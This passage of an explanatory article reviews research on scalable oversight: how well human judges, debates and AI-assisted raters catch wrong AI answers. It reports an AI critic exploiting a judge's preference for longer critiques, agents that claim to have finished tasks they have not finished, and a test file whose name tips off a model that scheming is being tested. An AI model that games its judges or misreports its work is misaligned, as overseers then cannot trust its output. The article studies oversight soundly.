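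The 106 participants spent about 1,700 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question, and were no more accurate than someone who accepted everything GPT-4 told them. Ten other people who did the research without seeing an AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them beat everyone in the main study.

After researching online, participants were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Even those earning $15 for each right answer became more confident. Recchia and colleagues attribute this increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. A wrong legal answer may state three rules correctly but misapply one, so a person who looks them up will find that all three are real and feel reassured.

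That explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. The questions were hard, and the same web pages might have misled people who had never seen the model's answer. Ten participants are too few to rule that out. Participants also moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, so they kept some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either did alone. The data suggest that, on factual questions, people may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

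### Does it help to hear both sides?

Debate is a proposal to help a human judge resist a persuasive model by having a second AI argue for the opposite answer. The judge then decides between them, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight, which lets people judge work they couldn't reliably check unaided.

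Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on factual claims about COVID-19. They chose 34 judges with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. In some sessions the judge questioned two AI debaters, and in others a single AI adviser that argued for the truth half the time. Debates raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With the single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

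In the reported counts, judges with a single adviser ended up agreeing with it in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the figures were about 82% and 63%. The two studies used different subjects, models and judges, so the close match is partly luck, but both suggest that a judge's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only about 1.3.

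*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as mirror-image molecules and images of black holes. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy stayed at about 50% among people who had a single adviser. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may have come from an unlucky start. Combining judges' votes and giving more weight to the more confident judges raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate brought no further improvement.

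The table applies the rates from these experiments to a set of answers, 10% of which are wrong. For debates, it assumes that the judge doesn't know which answer the model itself would give.

| What the judges had | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Odds of being right multiplied by | Share wrong after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot, for puzzles | 93% | 80% | 1.2 | 8.7% |
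| A model to question, for law, medicine and Lojban | 82% | 63% | 1.3 | 7.8% |
| One adviser, for COVID-19 claims | 84% | 63% | 1.3 | 7.7% |
| A debate, for COVID-19 claims | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 4.5% |
| A debate, for science and technology | 58% | 42% | 1.4 | 7.6% |
| A debate and a weighted vote, for science and technology | 65% | 35% | 1.9 | 5.6% |

In the best case, debate halves the share of errors, but the judges also reject 30% of the right answers. The comparison with a single adviser also favours debate, because few real models are wrong half the time. If the COVID-19 adviser had been right 90% of the time and judges had treated it the same way, they would have judged 79% of the claims correctly, compared with 70% after a debate. Debate gives more accurate judgements only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. It may still be worth using with a better model when missing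 an error does much more harm than rejecting a right answer.

The assumption that judges don't know the model's own answer may be hard to meet. Recchia and colleagues point out that judges will often have seen that answer or be able to guess it, and may lean towards it before the debate starts. AISI adds that dishonest human debaters in earlier studies could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

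Debate may do more good during training than in a single judgement. In another version of their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argued against each solution and earned the share of the judge's votes that the solution lost. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the solver trained on the true answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic but declined without one. Engineers who don't know the true answers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

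The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. Without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time. Limiting them to 150 words or fewer fixed this but left the critic less room to explain itself. Human judges might have different weaknesses, which an experiment with an AI judge wouldn't reveal.

### Should raters see an AI's verdict?

A rater can also work with an AI assistant that checks the answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with online workers who judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

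The assistant alone was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and the average rater on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of raters was right on 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave raters different parts of the assistant's output for the difficult sentences. Seeing only search results and quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). When raters also saw the reasoning and the verdict, their accuracy was 86% if the verdict was right, but significantly lower than that of unassisted raters if it was wrong. Using raters who saw only the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

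Showing people quotations without a verdict didn't mislead them, perhaps because they still had to decide what the quotations meant. A debate between two versions of the assistant made no clear difference. Jain and colleagues also mention CriticGPT, an earlier AI critic that outperformed individual people. People working with it did no better than the critic alone.

When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, showing evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the verdict with a confidence score now made raters less accurate than working alone. Unassisted accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably because of practice, although weaker raters may also have dropped out.

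### Would trained raters do better?

The human judges in these experiments were mostly online workers and freelancers. Professional raters usually have written guidelines, and their employers can measure how lenient they are by slipping in items whose correct rating is already known. If the employer shows raters how they did on these items, they also get ground-truth feedback. Without such feedback, participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did not learn that a chatbot was always wrong. The approval rates in the table may therefore be too pessimistic for a well-run rating team.

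A few checks can identify a lenient rater. Given 20 answers known to be wrong, a rater who approves 80% of wrong answers will pass about 16, and one who approves 40% will pass about eight. But if only one answer in ten is wrong, an employer who picks answers at random needs about 200 to get 20 wrong ones. Planting errors is quicker, but they have to resemble the model's real ones, because the trainee spacecraft operators who met one kind of failure learned to catch that kind and kept missing another.

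An employer also has to score raters separately on right and wrong answers. When 10% of answers are wrong, a rater who approves everything agrees with the answer key 90% of the time. The reviewers in the 10,000-answer example, who caught some errors, would agree with it only 85% of the time. Paying raters for overall agreement would reward them for not checking.

Recchia and colleagues found little sign in their second study that expertise protects raters. People who reported experience with medicine, law or invented languages did not give significantly better final estimates. This is weak evidence, since general medical experience may not help much with a specialised question about surgery.

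Trained raters may also distrust a model too much. The national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues studied lost accuracy by ignoring good advice. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw a correct verdict and the reasoning behind it still gave the wrong rating 14% of the time. Being too strict can distort training just as being too lenient can. The AI judges in *SLMJury* sometimes rejected correct mathematics because it used uncommon notation or an unusual derivation. If human raters do the same, training will steer a model away from good methods that its judges don't recognise.

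### Conditions for better judgement

None of these experiments tested a professional rating team over months of work, so we can only infer what such a team needs. The most important condition is probably that evaluators regularly find out whether answers they recently judged were correct, and that some of those answers are convincing but wrong. The results on assistance suggest showing evaluators evidence before any verdict, and checking periodically whether that still helps. Evaluators should also judge independently, because a vote can cancel out individual lapses but not a mistake that they have talked each other into.

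When people review an agent's work, the same reasoning favours giving them something the agent didn't produce, such as tests that another person wrote. An agent's own summary is a poor basis for approval if the agent sometimes reports finishing tasks that it hasn't finished. Designers of any review method should check whether it gives better results than accepting everything. The methods in both studies by Recchia and colleagues did no better than that.

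Reviewers get the least feedback where the model knows more than they do, which is the situation AISI's research agenda addresses. An employer can't write an answer key for questions that nobody on the staff can answer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval then concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Some of those errors may be ones that no person would make. In their example, an AI doing research puts the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which tips off the model it is testing. Known-answer checks built from human mistakes would not prepare reviewers for errors like this.

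Some questions that are too hard to judge today will have obvious answers later, like Goldman's eclipse, and employers could then use them to test raters' earlier judgements. They could also measure how lenient raters are on difficult problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, and assume that they are similarly lenient elsewhere. Neither approach works well for judging whether a new and more capable model is safe to release, which is the judgement that matters most in alignment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people might discover their mistake only after the model had done serious harm.
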